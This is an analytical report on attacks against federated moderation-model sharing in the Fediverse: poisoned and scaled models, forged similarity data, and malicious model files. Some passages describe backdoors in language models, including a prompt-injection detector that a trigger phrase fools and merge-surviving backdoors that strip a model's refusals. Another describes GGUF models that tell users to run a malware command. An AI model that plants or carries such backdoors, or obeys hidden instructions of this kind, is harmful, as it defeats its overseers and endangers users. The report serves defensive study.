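# Malicious participants in federated model sharing, and reputation systems such as EigenTrust as a defence

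## How servers share trained models and choose partners

In federated model sharing, independent participants each train a machine-learning model on their own data and share the model with one another without sharing the data. A participant with little data can use models from others with more. However, a dishonest participant can share a model built to do harm, or misdescribe its data so that others choose it as a partner. One proposed defence is a reputation system, which collects participants' ratings of one another and uses them to compute how much trust each deserves. EigenTrust, devised in 2003 for file-sharing networks, is the best-known example.

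Mastodon and Pleroma, for example, are free programs for running a social media site much like Twitter. Each copy runs on its own server, whose administrator sets the rules. The servers exchange posts through a common protocol, so users of one can follow users of another. People call this linking federation and the resulting network the Fediverse. Most of its moderators are unpaid. IFTAS's *The 2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Report Is Here* (2026), which summarises surveys by a non-profit that supports these moderators, gives an average of one moderator for every 3,500 users. One in five administrators and moderators reported trauma or exhaustion.

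Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, measured toxicity in 9.9 million posts from the 30 largest Pleroma servers they could reach. They used Perspective API, a Google service that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and counted any post scoring above 0.5 as toxic. By this measure, 12.15% of the posts were toxic. On 26 of the 30 servers, most of the toxic posts came from other servers.

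A classifier could do much of the sorting, but someone has to label examples for it. Bin Zia and colleagues scored classifiers by macro-F1. A class's F1 score combines the share of posts put in that class that belong there with the share of posts belonging there that the classifier found. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the toxic and non-toxic classes, and runs from 0 to 1. A classifier that labelled every post harmless would be right 88% of the time on these posts but score only about 0.47. A server's own classifier averaged 0.52 after 500 labelled posts and 0.75 after 10,000. Reaching 0.80 took more than 10,000, which is a lot of work for a volunteer.

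The study used labels from Perspective in place of administrators' decisions, which limits what its scores can show. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that the service ignores the conversation around a post and that its operator, Jigsaw, retrained it without version numbers or a change log. In one case they review, rescoring the same prompts with a later version roughly halved the number labelled toxic. The labelling can't be repeated after the service closes on 31 December 2026, the date given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The more serious limit is that using a single labeller gives all 30 servers the same standard of toxicity, which real administrators don't share.

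### Averaging a model or using it whole

Federated learning is the older form of the idea. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it for phones. A central coordinator sends out the current model, a random sample of phones train it further on their own data, and the coordinator averages what comes back, giving more weight to phones with more data:

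w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the list of parameters from phone k, nₖ is the number of training examples on that phone, and n is the total number of examples on all the phones in the sum. The average becomes the starting point for the next round.

Averaging parameters only makes sense between models with a common ancestor. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognize handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two networks performed badly when they had started from different random parameters, but it did better on the full dataset than either network alone when they had started from the same parameters.

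The alternative is to keep the received models separate, run several of them on each new post, and let them vote. The models don't need a common ancestor, because each only has to output an answer. In a three-way vote on a yes-or-no question, one bad model can decide the result only when the other two disagree, whereas in a plain average it moves every parameter, and the formula above doesn't limit how far.

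### ModPair: similar vocabulary, whole models, a vote

ModPair, the system that Bin Zia and colleagues proposed in 2022, works by voting. It begins with each server summarising the vocabulary of its posts as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per word. The entry is the word's tf-idf value (term frequency times inverse document frequency):

tfidf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t)

idf(t) = log[(1 + n) / (1 + df(t))] + 1

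The term tf(t, d) measures how often word t occurs in the server's text d, n is the number of posts on the server, and df(t) is the number of those posts that contain t. The second factor, idf, gives less weight to words that appear in many posts. With natural logarithms, on a server with 9,999 posts, a word found in all of them gets an idf of 1, while a word found in nine of them gets about 7.9.

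Each server publishes its vector at a fixed address, and by default every other server fetches a fresh copy once a week. The receiver then compares the vector with its own by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Since tf-idf entries are never negative, the result lies between 0 (no words in common) and 1 (the same words in the same proportions). Dividing by length lets a small server and a large one match perfectly if their users talk about the same things.

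Next, the server downloads the models of the k most similar servers. The published rule is to take the k others with the "smallest cosine similarity", which would select the least similar ones. This must be a slip, because the same description elsewhere refers to picking the "most similar instances". The downloads are small, averaging 3.2 MB, because the models are logistic regressions over word counts, which are simple enough to train on a Raspberry Pi. Finally, the server decides on each incoming post by a majority vote of the k models.

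Choosing partners by similarity matters because some models perform poorly on other servers. The model from an adult-themed server scored 0.95 on its own server but averaged 0.69 on the other 29. The model that transferred best averaged 0.89 on other servers. To test whether vocabulary could predict how well a model transfers, Bin Zia and colleagues compared ModPair's choices with those of an oracle that had access to every model's performance on every server. On average, 83% of ModPair's picks were correct with k set to 3, and 74% were correct with a single pick. Voting with three picked models gave an average macro-F1 of 0.89, 5.9% better than the servers' own models.

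That result is good, but the conditions were favourable. The donor models were trained on 80% of all the posts on their servers, all labelled, so the experiment assumes that somebody in the network has done the labelling that volunteers find so hard. Servers in a federation also hold copies of the same posts, so some of a donor's training posts may well have appeared in a receiver's test data, which would inflate the score.

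Comparing every server with every other takes many more exchanges of vectors as the network grows, and 1,360 Pleroma servers would need about 1.8 million. ModPair therefore has an optional step that narrows the candidates first. Each server ranks the others by follower links between their users and its own, keeps the top five, and looks for its three closest matches among those. This reduces the number of exchanges to 6,800 and lowers the average score by only 1.1%, apparently because people tend to follow accounts on servers that discuss the same subjects.

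### FedMod: shared hashtags, averaged parameters

Several of the same researchers later tried to do without the well-labelled donors. In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, Bin Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) built FedMod, which applies federated learning with no central coordinator. They sampled 50 Mastodon servers, half with more users than average and half with fewer, and allowed each only 128 labelled posts, in eight batches of 16. All the servers began from the same pre-trained language model, multilingual BERT, which gave their models the common starting point that averaging needs.

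FedMod servers choose partners by comparing lists of trending hashtags. The similarity of two lists A and B is their Jaccard similarity, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the number of hashtags on both lists divided by the number of distinct hashtags across the two. After each round of local training, a server requests the current parameters of the two servers with the most similar lists and averages them with its own. The cycle repeats every 24 hours by default.

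The servers reached an average macro-F1 of 0.71 on harmful posts, against 0.63 when each worked alone. (This figure is not comparable with ModPair's 0.89, which was measured on different posts, with a narrower definition of harm and far more labels.) Bin Zia and colleagues also ran FedMod with partners drawn at random. The score on harmful posts was then about 0.69, so most of the gain came from having any partners at all. In a second task, detecting posts by automated accounts, servers scored 0.69 alone, 0.70 with random partners and 0.73 with similar ones, so most of the gain came from choosing similar partners. This comparison matters for security because an attacker can falsify similarity data, and how much a network would lose by ignoring them seems to depend heavily on the task.

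A third design chooses partners by size rather than similarity. In *Decentralised Moderation for Interoperable Social Networks*, Agarwal, Raman and colleagues (2024) had each small Pleroma server take the model of the largest server it federates with and train it further on local conversations. The smallest servers detected no toxic posts on their own, a score of 0, but reached 0.88 with the borrowed model.

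A server with a good graphics card can now run an open language model instead of sharing classifiers. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested freely downloadable models that each fit on one consumer card, with no local training. On posts from the network Bluesky, the models caught 81–97% of rule-breaking posts and correctly passed 91–100% of the rest, about as well as commercial models. This weakens the case for swapping small classifiers that detect general rudeness or threats. The models are less help to a community with unusual rules, since giving a language model a set of rules does not fully govern what it does with them, as Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. Mastodon's developers are building other shared tools instead of model exchange. In *Sovereign Tech Agency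 funding* (2026), they promise shared blocklists by the end of 2026 and an opt-in content-scanning service, which servers may run jointly, by mid-2027.

### What a receiving server takes on trust

An administrator who turns on ModPair relies on the sender for the vector, the model and the sender's identity. Each server computes its own vector, and the protocol does not check that the published vector matches the server's posts. The receiving server includes the model in the vote without first testing it on its own posts. FedMod uses a hashtag list instead of the vector and averages the parameters as they arrive. The design of Agarwal and colleagues needs no similarity data, but it relies entirely on one model from one sender, chosen for size.

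A server's identity is the weakest of these supports because it is little more than a domain name. Anyone can download the Mastodon code and host a server (IFTAS, *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain*, 2026).

The ModPair paper discusses malicious servers in one short paragraph, warning that "malicious instances could purposefully provide invalid models or tf-idf vectors". Its mitigation is the initial selection of partners by follower links, which it expects to favour trustworthy servers. It calls the subject "ripe for further exploration" and suggests that earlier work on peer-to-peer reputation would be extremely useful, citing EigenTrust, which combines every peer's ratings of the others into one trust score each. In the FedMod paper, Bin Zia and colleagues found that partners with opposite moderation policies worsen the results. They close by noting that malicious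 actors could do this on purpose, and list reputation schemes and other ways of choosing partners as future work. Neither team built or tested such a defence.

Follower links probably make an attack harder, but it is hard to say by how much because ModPair's evaluation contained no attacker. Two recent spam incidents in the Fediverse give reason for doubt. IFTAS's *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026) describes a campaign in September 2026 that created accounts in bulk across many servers and changed its approach several times within days, quickly overcoming each countermeasure. Someone who can register accounts in bulk can also make them follow whomever they like. A month later, spam came from many hijacked accounts on the server TechHub (Hof, 2026, in *Fediverse Report*). The accounts belonged to legitimate users, so the administrators could not simply ban them all, and long-standing follower links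 would have made them look trustworthy. Neither incident involved shared models, but they show the kind of opponent a model-sharing network would meet.

### What an attacker might want

The crudest way to do general damage is to share a model that makes so many mistakes that the receiving server either fills with abuse or deletes its own users' harmless posts. This attack is also the easiest to notice, because users complain.

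A spammer or a harassment group benefits more from a targeted error. The model works well on nearly everything and fails only on the posts that matter to the attacker, such as links to one site or insults aimed at one person. An administrator who checks the model's overall accuracy would not notice the problem.

An attacker may also want to influence moderation. It could do this with a model that works properly but draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable content where the attacker prefers, on many servers at once. In ModPair's results, ten models were enough to serve all 30 servers, which suggests how far such influence could reach. Bin Zia and colleagues raise the same worry about honest participants, noting that a small set of large servers could come to bias moderation across the network.

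### Malice, error and disagreement

A model's poor performance on the receiver's posts is weak evidence of an attack, because the sender's administrator may have labelled carelessly. Scattered mistakes from careless labelling do limited harm, since models trained by different people tend to make different mistakes, and voting or averaging across the models cancels many of them.

The sender may also have labelled its posts carefully, but by different rules from the receiver's. Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026), in *Federating Governance*, analysed 28,910 rules from 6,660 Mastodon servers and found that rules against harassment, hate speech and illegal content dominate on servers of every size. But each community writes its own rules, and communities that agree harassment is wrong can still disagree about what counts as harassment. An adult-themed server that labels sexual posts harmless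 is applying its policy correctly, but its model will still fail on a server for schoolteachers.

Model sharing seems to tolerate moderate disagreement between servers about what counts as harmful. In one FedMod test, half of the servers labelled a post harmful only if its Perspective score passed 0.8, while the rest kept the threshold at 0.5. The average score of the servers using 0.8 fell by 2.73%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Completely reversing the labels did real harm when a large enough share of servers did it. In that case, sabotage can't be told apart from sincere disagreement by the model alone, since a saboteur and a community with inverted standards would send the same one.

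So the three cases differ in intent, which a receiver cannot observe. It can observe errors on its own posts, and whether they are scattered or follow a pattern. A rating built from those errors measures how well a sender suits this receiver rather than how honest the sender is, and the difference is greatest for honest servers with unusual communities. Fediverse moderators already know this problem from blocklists, the shared lists of servers to cut off. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, compared five widely used lists and interviewed twelve Mastodon moderators. The lists differed considerably in their criteria and in how openly their keepers explained entries, and the moderators worried about blocking servers that had done nothing wrong. The moderators suggested improvements including category filters, collaborative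 voting, and receipts showing why a server is on the list.

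## Poisoned models and what they do to the receiver

The harm a poisoned model does depends on what is wrong with it and on how the receiver combines it with other models. ModPair's servers combine several models by voting, while FedMod's servers average the parameters of several models into one. A poisoned model that is nearly harmless under one of these rules can do severe damage under the other.

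### One bad vote in three

The simplest poisoned model is a useless one, such as a classifier with random parameters. Suppose a server lets three models vote on whether a post is toxic. Two of them are honest, each is right on 90% of posts, and their mistakes are independent. On 81% of posts both are right, and the third vote makes no difference. On another 18% exactly one of them is right, so the third model decides. If the third model is right with probability q, the vote is right with probability

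0.81 + 0.18q

When a third honest model (q = 0.9) joins two others, the majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If the third model guesses at random instead, the vote is right 90% of the time, no better than one honest model alone. If the third model is always wrong, the figure is 81%. If two of the three models are always wrong, the vote is never right, because they outvote the honest one on every post.

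In practice, an attacker can't build a model that is always wrong, because that would require inverting the output of a perfect classifier. The attacker can instead take well-labelled posts, swap the "toxic" and "harmless" labels, and train as usual. If a model trained on the correct labels would be right on 90% of posts, the flipped one is right on 10%, and the vote's accuracy falls to 82.8%.

An attacker who only wants abuse to get through can share a model that labels every post "harmless", which takes no training. The server then misses 19% of toxic posts instead of 2.8%, but its accuracy on harmless posts rises to 99%. If 12% of posts are toxic, roughly the share on the Pleroma servers, overall accuracy falls only from 97.2% to 96.8%.

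These figures assume that models make mistakes independently. Real models' mistakes overlap, particularly when servers choose models for having similar data, so three honest models gain less from voting than the formula predicts. The overlap also means that honest models split their votes less often, so a lone attacker has fewer chances to decide the result.

ModPair's evaluation came closest to testing how poisoned models affect the receiver. Bin Zia and colleagues flipped the labels on a random sample of up to 25% of each server's training posts. At 25%, a server using only its own model lost 11.9% of its macro-F1 on average, while a server that let three selected models vote lost 4.4%.

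That is reassuring about careless administrators, but it isn't a test against an attacker who adapts to the system. Random flips spread errors thinly across every subject and all three voters, so the voters are seldom wrong about the same post. An attacker would concentrate its errors on the posts it cares about and try to control two of the three votes, for instance by publishing false similarity data under two names.

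### Wrong about one subject

A second ModPair experiment tested consistent labelling errors. Each server relabelled every post in its most popular topic, excluding general conversation, as harmless. Performance fell by 4.7% with a single model and 2.2% with voting. Bin Zia and colleagues attribute the small loss to the pairing of similar servers, which had relabelled similar topics.

An attacker would target a subject that matters to the receiver, and the damage could be hard to see in an overall score. In the ModPair data, 3.7% of the posts written on the 30 servers were about gender and other human-rights subjects. Perspective marked 46.3% of those posts toxic, the highest share for any topic. A model that labelled every post on those subjects non-toxic would make at most 1.7 extra mistakes per hundred posts overall. Yet it would let through about 9% of all toxic posts, and users who discuss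 those subjects would see most of them. The change would show more clearly in macro-F1 than in accuracy.

### One bad term in an average

If a receiver averages models, an attacker can determine the result by scaling up its own model's parameters. Scaling doesn't help the attacker if the receiver combines the models by voting, because a classifier with every parameter multiplied by 100 still has one vote.

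Take a model with a single parameter. The receiver's own value is 1.0 and an honest peer sends 1.2. If the attacker sends −5.2, the average is

(1.0 + 1.2 − 5.2) / 3 = −1.0

The attacker can choose this result in advance. To move the average to any target t, it sends 3t minus the sum of the other two values. It has to know or guess those values, but honest models become similar after many rounds of averaging with one another, so the last model it received is a reasonable guess. Some averaging rules, including the original federated-learning formula, give more weight to participants with more training examples. If participants report their own counts, an attacker can claim a million examples and shift the average without sending an unusual model value.

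Flipping labels alone does much less damage than also scaling up the parameters. In a logistic regression, swapping the two labels reverses the sign of every parameter. Suppose two honest servers both have parameters w, and the attacker sends −w. The average is w/3, which puts every post in the same class as w does, but with less confidence. If the attacker sends −10w instead, the average is −8w/3, and every decision is reversed.

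FedMod's language models are not linear, so this sum does not apply to them exactly, but Bin Zia and colleagues did test FedMod with flipped labels. They made a random quarter of the 50 servers label every post the wrong way round. The average score of the remaining servers fell by 8.21% but was still 4.68% better than if they had trained alone. When half of the servers reversed their labels, sharing left the rest worse off than training alone.

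The number of partners probably explains much of this. Each server averages its own parameters with those of two others. If servers picked partners at random and a quarter of all servers were reversed, about 44% of the honest servers would have at least one reversed partner, but only 6% would have two. With half of the servers reversed, those shares would rise to 75% and 25%.

Bin Zia and colleagues call the test "purposefully unrealistic" because they meant it as an extreme case of disagreement about policy. But it is mild as an attack, because the reversed servers trained in the ordinary way and sent parameters of ordinary size. They did nothing to attract more partners, and they did not change their behaviour when the attack stopped working.

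Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) tested oversized parameters in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* by simulating 50 peers learning to recognise handwritten digits, five of them attackers. In every round, the attackers pushed their parameters in the same random direction, by 64 times the length of their original parameter vector. After 30 rounds, the attack had lowered the honest peers' accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the attackers were at random places in the network, and by about 21 points when they were in the best places. The models still worked despite such large changes, probably because every honest peer kept training on its own data between rounds, which repaired part of the damage.

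### Backdoors

The models described so far make mistakes on ordinary posts, which a receiver might notice. A backdoored model works normally until a post contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a particular word.

Putting a backdoor into a classifier like ModPair's takes no training. A logistic regression over word counts gives each post the score

s = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the number of times word j appears in the post, wⱼ is that word's weight and b is a constant. The classifier marks the post toxic if s is above zero. An attacker can train an honest model, add a made-up word to its vocabulary and give that word a weight of −100. Posts without the word get exactly the same scores as before, and virtually any post with it passes. A large positive weight on someone's name has the opposite effect, and the server would then flag every post that mentions the person. Anyone who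 reads through the weights can spot a crude version of this, although an attacker could spread the effect over several rare but real words.

A neural network's parameters are hard to read, and an attacker needs few examples to plant a backdoor in one. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned a text classifier that resembles a moderation filter. The classifier was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts a large model for one task. It sorted messages to an AI system into benign ones and "injections", which are meant to slip the system hostile instructions.

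Lelle took 546 ordinary training examples and added copies of injections that began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "benign". Ten copies had no effect. With 25, every injection in the test set passed as benign when it began with the phrase, while accuracy on ordinary messages was 95.7%, the same as for the clean adapter. A model with 7 billion parameters needed only about 15 copies.

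The backdoor also responded to other RFC numbers (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards), with an average success rate of 96%. The rate was 17% for similarly worded references to other kinds of standards, so an administrator who suspected that the trigger was some kind of citation could test several citations and still miss it.

Voting limits a backdoor as it limits any other bad model. If one of three models is backdoored, the two honest models don't respond to the trigger, and under the earlier assumptions 19% of the toxic posts that carry it get through. Two backdoored models let through all of them. In the design by Agarwal and colleagues, which relies on one borrowed model, a single backdoor is enough to let these posts through, unless the small server's further training happens to remove it.

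### How a backdoor spreads from peer to peer

When peers average parameters, a backdoor can reach servers that never exchanged updates with the attacker. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) simulated 60 peers learning to recognise handwritten digits, each with its own 5,200 images. In every round, each peer trained on its images, sent its update to its neighbours and averaged the updates it received.

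Three of the peers, or 5%, were attackers. They added a trigger pattern to half of their training images and labelled those images as one chosen digit. They also multiplied their updates by ten so that averaging would not remove the backdoor.

Syros and colleagues ran the attack on three network shapes: a random network, a "small-world" network in which tightly knit groups are only a few steps apart, and a "scale-free" network in which a few hubs have most of the connections. Within 200 rounds on all three, the peers' models, on average, recognised at least 95% of clean images correctly and misread 99% of images with the trigger as the attackers' digit.

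The attackers' position in the network mattered mainly early on. While the models' accuracy was in the low 90s, attackers in well-connected positions were generally about twice as successful as those in random ones. By the time accuracy reached 97%, the backdoor worked almost every time, regardless of the attackers' position. Attackers who could see only 20% of the network and had to choose positions within it still reached a 98% success rate.

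The scale-free network was the most vulnerable, because attackers who capture a hub reach many peers at once. Social media has a similar weakness, since a few servers tend to be much larger than the rest. Uneven data also helped the attackers. When some peers had few examples of certain digits, fewer honest peers could counter the false examples with correct ones. Servers with different communities also have uneven data, which leaves them similarly exposed.

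In a harder test with colour photographs and 30 peers, a single attacker successfully planted the backdoor even though it poisoned only 0.5% of its training images and did not amplify its updates.

Time seems to matter more. Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested backdoors, again with five attackers among 50 peers. The attackers poisoned 20% of their images, used no amplification and had only 30 rounds. The average success rate was between 17% and 41% with random positions, depending on the shape of the network, and between 45% and 65% with the best positions. FedMod's cycle runs once a day, so 30 rounds would take a month and 200 rounds more than six months. So an attacker has reason to be patient, and a short trial might make a network look safer than it is.

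To find good positions without running the training, Gabrielli and Tolomei calculated how much of the honest peers' averaging would trace back to the attackers:

Φ = (1 / |H|) Σᵢ Σₖ Σₜ (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ

Here i runs over the set H of honest peers, k over the attackers, and t over all rounds from 1. W is the matrix of averaging weights, and its entry for i and k is the weight peer i gives to peer k's parameters. The same entry of W to the power t is the weight that reaches i from k after t rounds of averaging, including what arrives through other peers.

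Positions chosen this way beat simpler rules on nearly every network. Picking the peers with the most neighbours worked well where there were hubs, with a 50% success rate on the scale-free network against 34% for attackers who spread themselves out. On a network of tightly knit groups, spreading out did better, with 46% against 39%. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that attackers should spread out because the most central peers often sit close together and influence the same neighbours.

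Honest peers do much of the spreading of backdoors. A peer that averages in a malicious model takes on part of its backdoor and passes it along in its own updates. This makes blame hard to assign, because the peer that delivered the backdoor may have unknowingly received it from another.

All of these experiments used images and a fixed network. A FedMod server averages only with partners it has picked, which makes an attack harder because the attacker must first be selected. But an attacker that is one of two partners has more influence, since it supplies a third of the average, whereas a peer in Syros and colleagues' small-world network had 12 neighbours on average. Using ten partners instead of two would cut one attacker's weight to an eleventh, and in FedMod's tests that change improved scores on harmful posts by 4.22%. However, a server with ten partners is also more likely to have an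 attacker among them.

### Backdoors built to survive merging

Many people now combine language models by merging, which means adding together the changes that different developers made to the same base model. A merge usually happens only once, so an attacker can't keep resubmitting its backdoor.

An ordinary backdoor may not survive merging. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged a backdoored version of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 with two clean versions trained for other tasks, one of which was detecting hate speech in tweets. A standard backdoor worked 100% of the time before the merge and 0% afterwards, presumably because merging shrank each contributor's changes.

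Yuan and colleagues then built a backdoor for the purpose. They trained one copy of the base model on a mixture of unrelated data, and a second copy on a poisoned version of the same data. They subtracted the first copy's parameters from the second's to isolate the changes that carried the backdoor. They discarded a share of these changes, mostly small ones, then scaled up the rest and added them to the base model. Finally, they trained the resulting model on the task they would advertise, so that it would perform as a user expected.

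This backdoor worked 92–100% of the time after merging, across four merging methods, without using any knowledge of the other models. It also affected the hate-speech task, which the attacker's model had never been trained for. With one of the methods, accuracy on ordinary tweets was 84.8%, compared with 85.8% for a merge of clean models. As in the one-parameter example, the attacker makes its contribution large enough to survive the averaging.

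A malicious adapter can survive a merge because of where its changes are, as well as their size. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, includes a test of an attack in which the useful adapter changes only the attention layers and the malicious one changes only the feed-forward layers, so neither overwrites the other. A small Qwen model refused 98–99% of a set of 99 harmful requests before the merge and 9–10% afterwards.

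### Files that run code

A malicious model file can attack the receiving server when the server opens it, before the model has classified any posts. Voting and averaging therefore offer no protection.

This is possible because some file formats store more than numbers. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other programs. A server that loaded a pickle file from a stranger could therefore let the stranger run programs on it. Bin Zia and colleagues built ModPair's classifiers with scikit-learn, a Python library whose users commonly save models as pickle files, but the paper does not name the format that servers exchange.

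Attackers already upload malicious files to Hugging Face, a public site that hosts more than three million models. The Next Web (2026) describes a technique called nullifAI, which puts malicious code at the start of a pickle file and compresses the file in an unusual way that breaks the site's scanner. Some of the malicious files found on the site gave the attacker remote control of the receiver's machine, and others stole login details.

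*Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (CSO Online, 2026) describes a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool that included a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. Hugging Face logged 244,000 downloads before removing it, though this is not a count of victims. The fake copied the real model's description almost word for word, which seems to have been enough to attract attention.

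Settings meant to block such code have also failed. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) described a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for loading language models. A malicious model could run its code even when the user had told the library not to trust outside code. The next month, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) covered three similar flaws in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models.

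A more indirect attack works without the file running any code when it loads. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all of the site's public models in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total, in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. In two of the five, the attacker had attached a Windows program to the end of the file, which the loading software does not read. Hidden instructions made the model begin its answers with a command for the user to run, and that command unpacked the program.

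The attacker uploaded those two models on 22 and 24 November and added the instructions only on 26 November (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). A user who tried the first version would have seen it behave normally. Servers that fetch new models from one another on a schedule face the same problem, because a later model can be malicious even if the first was good.

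Malicious code is the easiest danger in this section to prevent by design. The Safetensors format stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them, and its loader rejects files containing any other data, so an attacker cannot attach a program. FedMod's servers already have the same language model, so they need to exchange only the numbers to put into it. A ModPair server could accept a plain list of words and weights and build the classifier with its own software.

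## False similarity data and how it wins selection

A poisoned model does no damage until another server selects it. ModPair and FedMod servers choose partners by self-reported data, so an attacker can win selection by publishing false data. The victim's data are public too, so the attacker knows what to publish.

### Copying the victim's vector

In ModPair, an attacker can download the victim's word vector and publish it as its own, even if it has no users, posts or labels. Servers publish their vectors and models separately, with no link between them, so the attacker can offer any model alongside the copied vector.

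Suppose the vocabulary has only three words and the victim's vector is (3, 4, 0). An honest peer publishes (4, 3, 0). Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96

An honest peer with the vector (0, 3, 4) scores 12 / 25 = 0.48. The attacker's copy scores 25 / 25 = 1.00, the highest possible. If the attacker runs three servers with the same copied vector, they take all three places in the victim's vote and the honest peer comes fourth, even though its vector and model are unchanged.

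If the victim refuses vectors identical to its own, the attacker can send a slightly different one. The vector (3, 4, 1) scores 0.98, still higher than the honest peer. A ceiling on similarity, say 0.97, isn't much better, because the attacker can aim just below it and the ceiling would also exclude honest servers that really are close matches.

Deceiving many victims is harder than deceiving one. If a second victim has the vector (0, 4, 3), a compromise such as (3, 8, 3) scores 0.91 with both victims and loses to the honest peer at 0.96. To win selection by every victim, the attacker needs a separate server for each community, or one server that gives each visitor a different vector. The second option is possible in ModPair because servers fetch vectors separately and don't compare the copies they receive.

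A receiver could test a vector by downloading some of the sender's public posts and counting the words. This would expose a server that copied its vector and has no matching posts, but not an attacker who follows the same accounts as the victim's users, since a server imports the posts of every account its users follow. If the vector covers imported posts, as ModPair's training data did, the attacker's true vector would be close to the victim's, and the attacker would only have to lie about what its model does.

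### Whose follows count

In ModPair, the only obstacle to such an attack is the optional shortlist based on follower links. Bin Zia and colleagues describe the ranking as "the number of followers in the target instance", but don't specify whose follows count.

The shortlist offers almost no protection if follows from the attacker's users count, because the attacker can create any number of accounts on its own server.

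FedMod has a similar optional shortlist with a clearer rule. According to Bin Zia and colleagues, each server counts the accounts on another server that its own users follow. This is better because someone on the victim's server has to create the link. However, the rule counts the accounts followed rather than the people following them. An attacker who registers one account on the victim's server can raise the count by a thousand by following a thousand accounts on the attacker's own server.

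A safer rule would count how many of the victim's established users follow at least one account on the other server. "Established" might mean that the account is at least a year old and has received replies from other local users. A thousand follows from one account would count once, and follows from new accounts would not count at all. The attacker would have to prepare accounts long in advance, hijack existing ones, or run an account that real users want to follow. The last is probably the easiest. People follow an account because they like its posts, so their follows are not evidence that the server's administrator trains honest models.

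The rule would also protect small servers less. If only four established users follow anyone on the fifth-ranked server, an attacker's server needs five such users to take its place. Once two of the attacker's servers are on a shortlist of five, copied vectors give them two of the three votes.

Using a follower-based shortlist would give honest servers worse results, though apparently not by much. In FedMod's tests, a shortlist of five lowered the average score on harmful posts by 2.81%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. For 56% of the servers, the shortlist included the most similar server in the whole sample. Counting only established users could do worse, particularly for new servers that few people follow yet, and neither team tested this.

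### Forging a list of hashtags

FedMod's hashtag lists, which each server reports through a standard Mastodon address, are even easier to forge than word vectors because they are short.

Suppose the victim and an honest peer each list ten hashtags and have five in common. Their similarity is 5 / 15, or 0.33. An attacker who copies the victim's whole list scores 1.00, but a partial copy is enough. A list with seven of the victim's hashtags and three others scores 7 / 13, or 0.54, which easily beats the honest peer and looks ordinary. Two servers with such lists would fill both partner places, and if the victim gives their models the same weight as its own, they would supply two-thirds of its average.

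A receiver could check the sender's hashtag counts against its public posts, but the attacker could publish automated posts with the right hashtags. These posts might not stand out. In the FedMod data, 19.38% of posts came from accounts that declared themselves to be bots, and bot posts appeared on all 50 servers, including 13 that ban them.

Choosing partners at random would remove the reward for lying about similarity. If an attacker ran two of the 50 servers, an honest server drawing two partners at random would get at least one of the attacker's about 8% of the time, and both less than once in a thousand draws. If the server chose by similarity instead, the attacker could forge hashtags and get both places every time. But random choice gives up some of the benefit of sharing. In FedMod's third task, predicting which posts carry a content warning, similar partners improved on training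 alone by 9.43% and random ones by 3.77%.

A network could also give self-reported data less weight. *Behind EvoMap* (2026) examined a network where AI agents share reusable work, which is ranked partly on the agents' own descriptions of it. Inflating those descriptions from typical to ideal values raised an item's score only from 38.6 to 40.2. That increase could still change a close ranking. In ModPair, by contrast, selection from the shortlist depends entirely on each server's own vector.

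### Attackers who imitate their neighbours

Experiments on recommender systems give some idea of what an attacker can do once it resembles its victims. *Poisoning Decentralized Collaborative Recommender System and Its Countermeasures* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) examines systems in which each user's device has its own recommendation model. Each device improves its model by exchanging gradients, the parameter changes calculated during training, with 50 "neighbours" whose users have similar tastes.

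Unlike ModPair, these systems have a central server that assigns the neighbours. The weakness remains because the server compares tables of numbers that represent the items in each user's model, and the users upload those tables themselves.

In the PAMN attack, malicious users try to get particular items recommended. Each one invents a history of 30 random items and updates its item table with its neighbours' gradients, which keeps it similar to them. It then adjusts the table until the chosen items outrank its current top recommendations, and sends the resulting gradients to its neighbours.

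Attackers who all looked alike would reach only one group of users. PAMN therefore trains each attacker's profile, the list of numbers representing its tastes, to minimise

L = L_rec − λ Σₖ ‖uᵢ − uₖ‖

Here L_rec is the ordinary recommendation error, uᵢ is the attacker's profile, uₖ is the profile of attacker k, and λ weights the second term. Because that term is subtracted, the total falls as the attackers' profiles move apart. Attackers whose profiles cover many tastes can become neighbours of many kinds of users.

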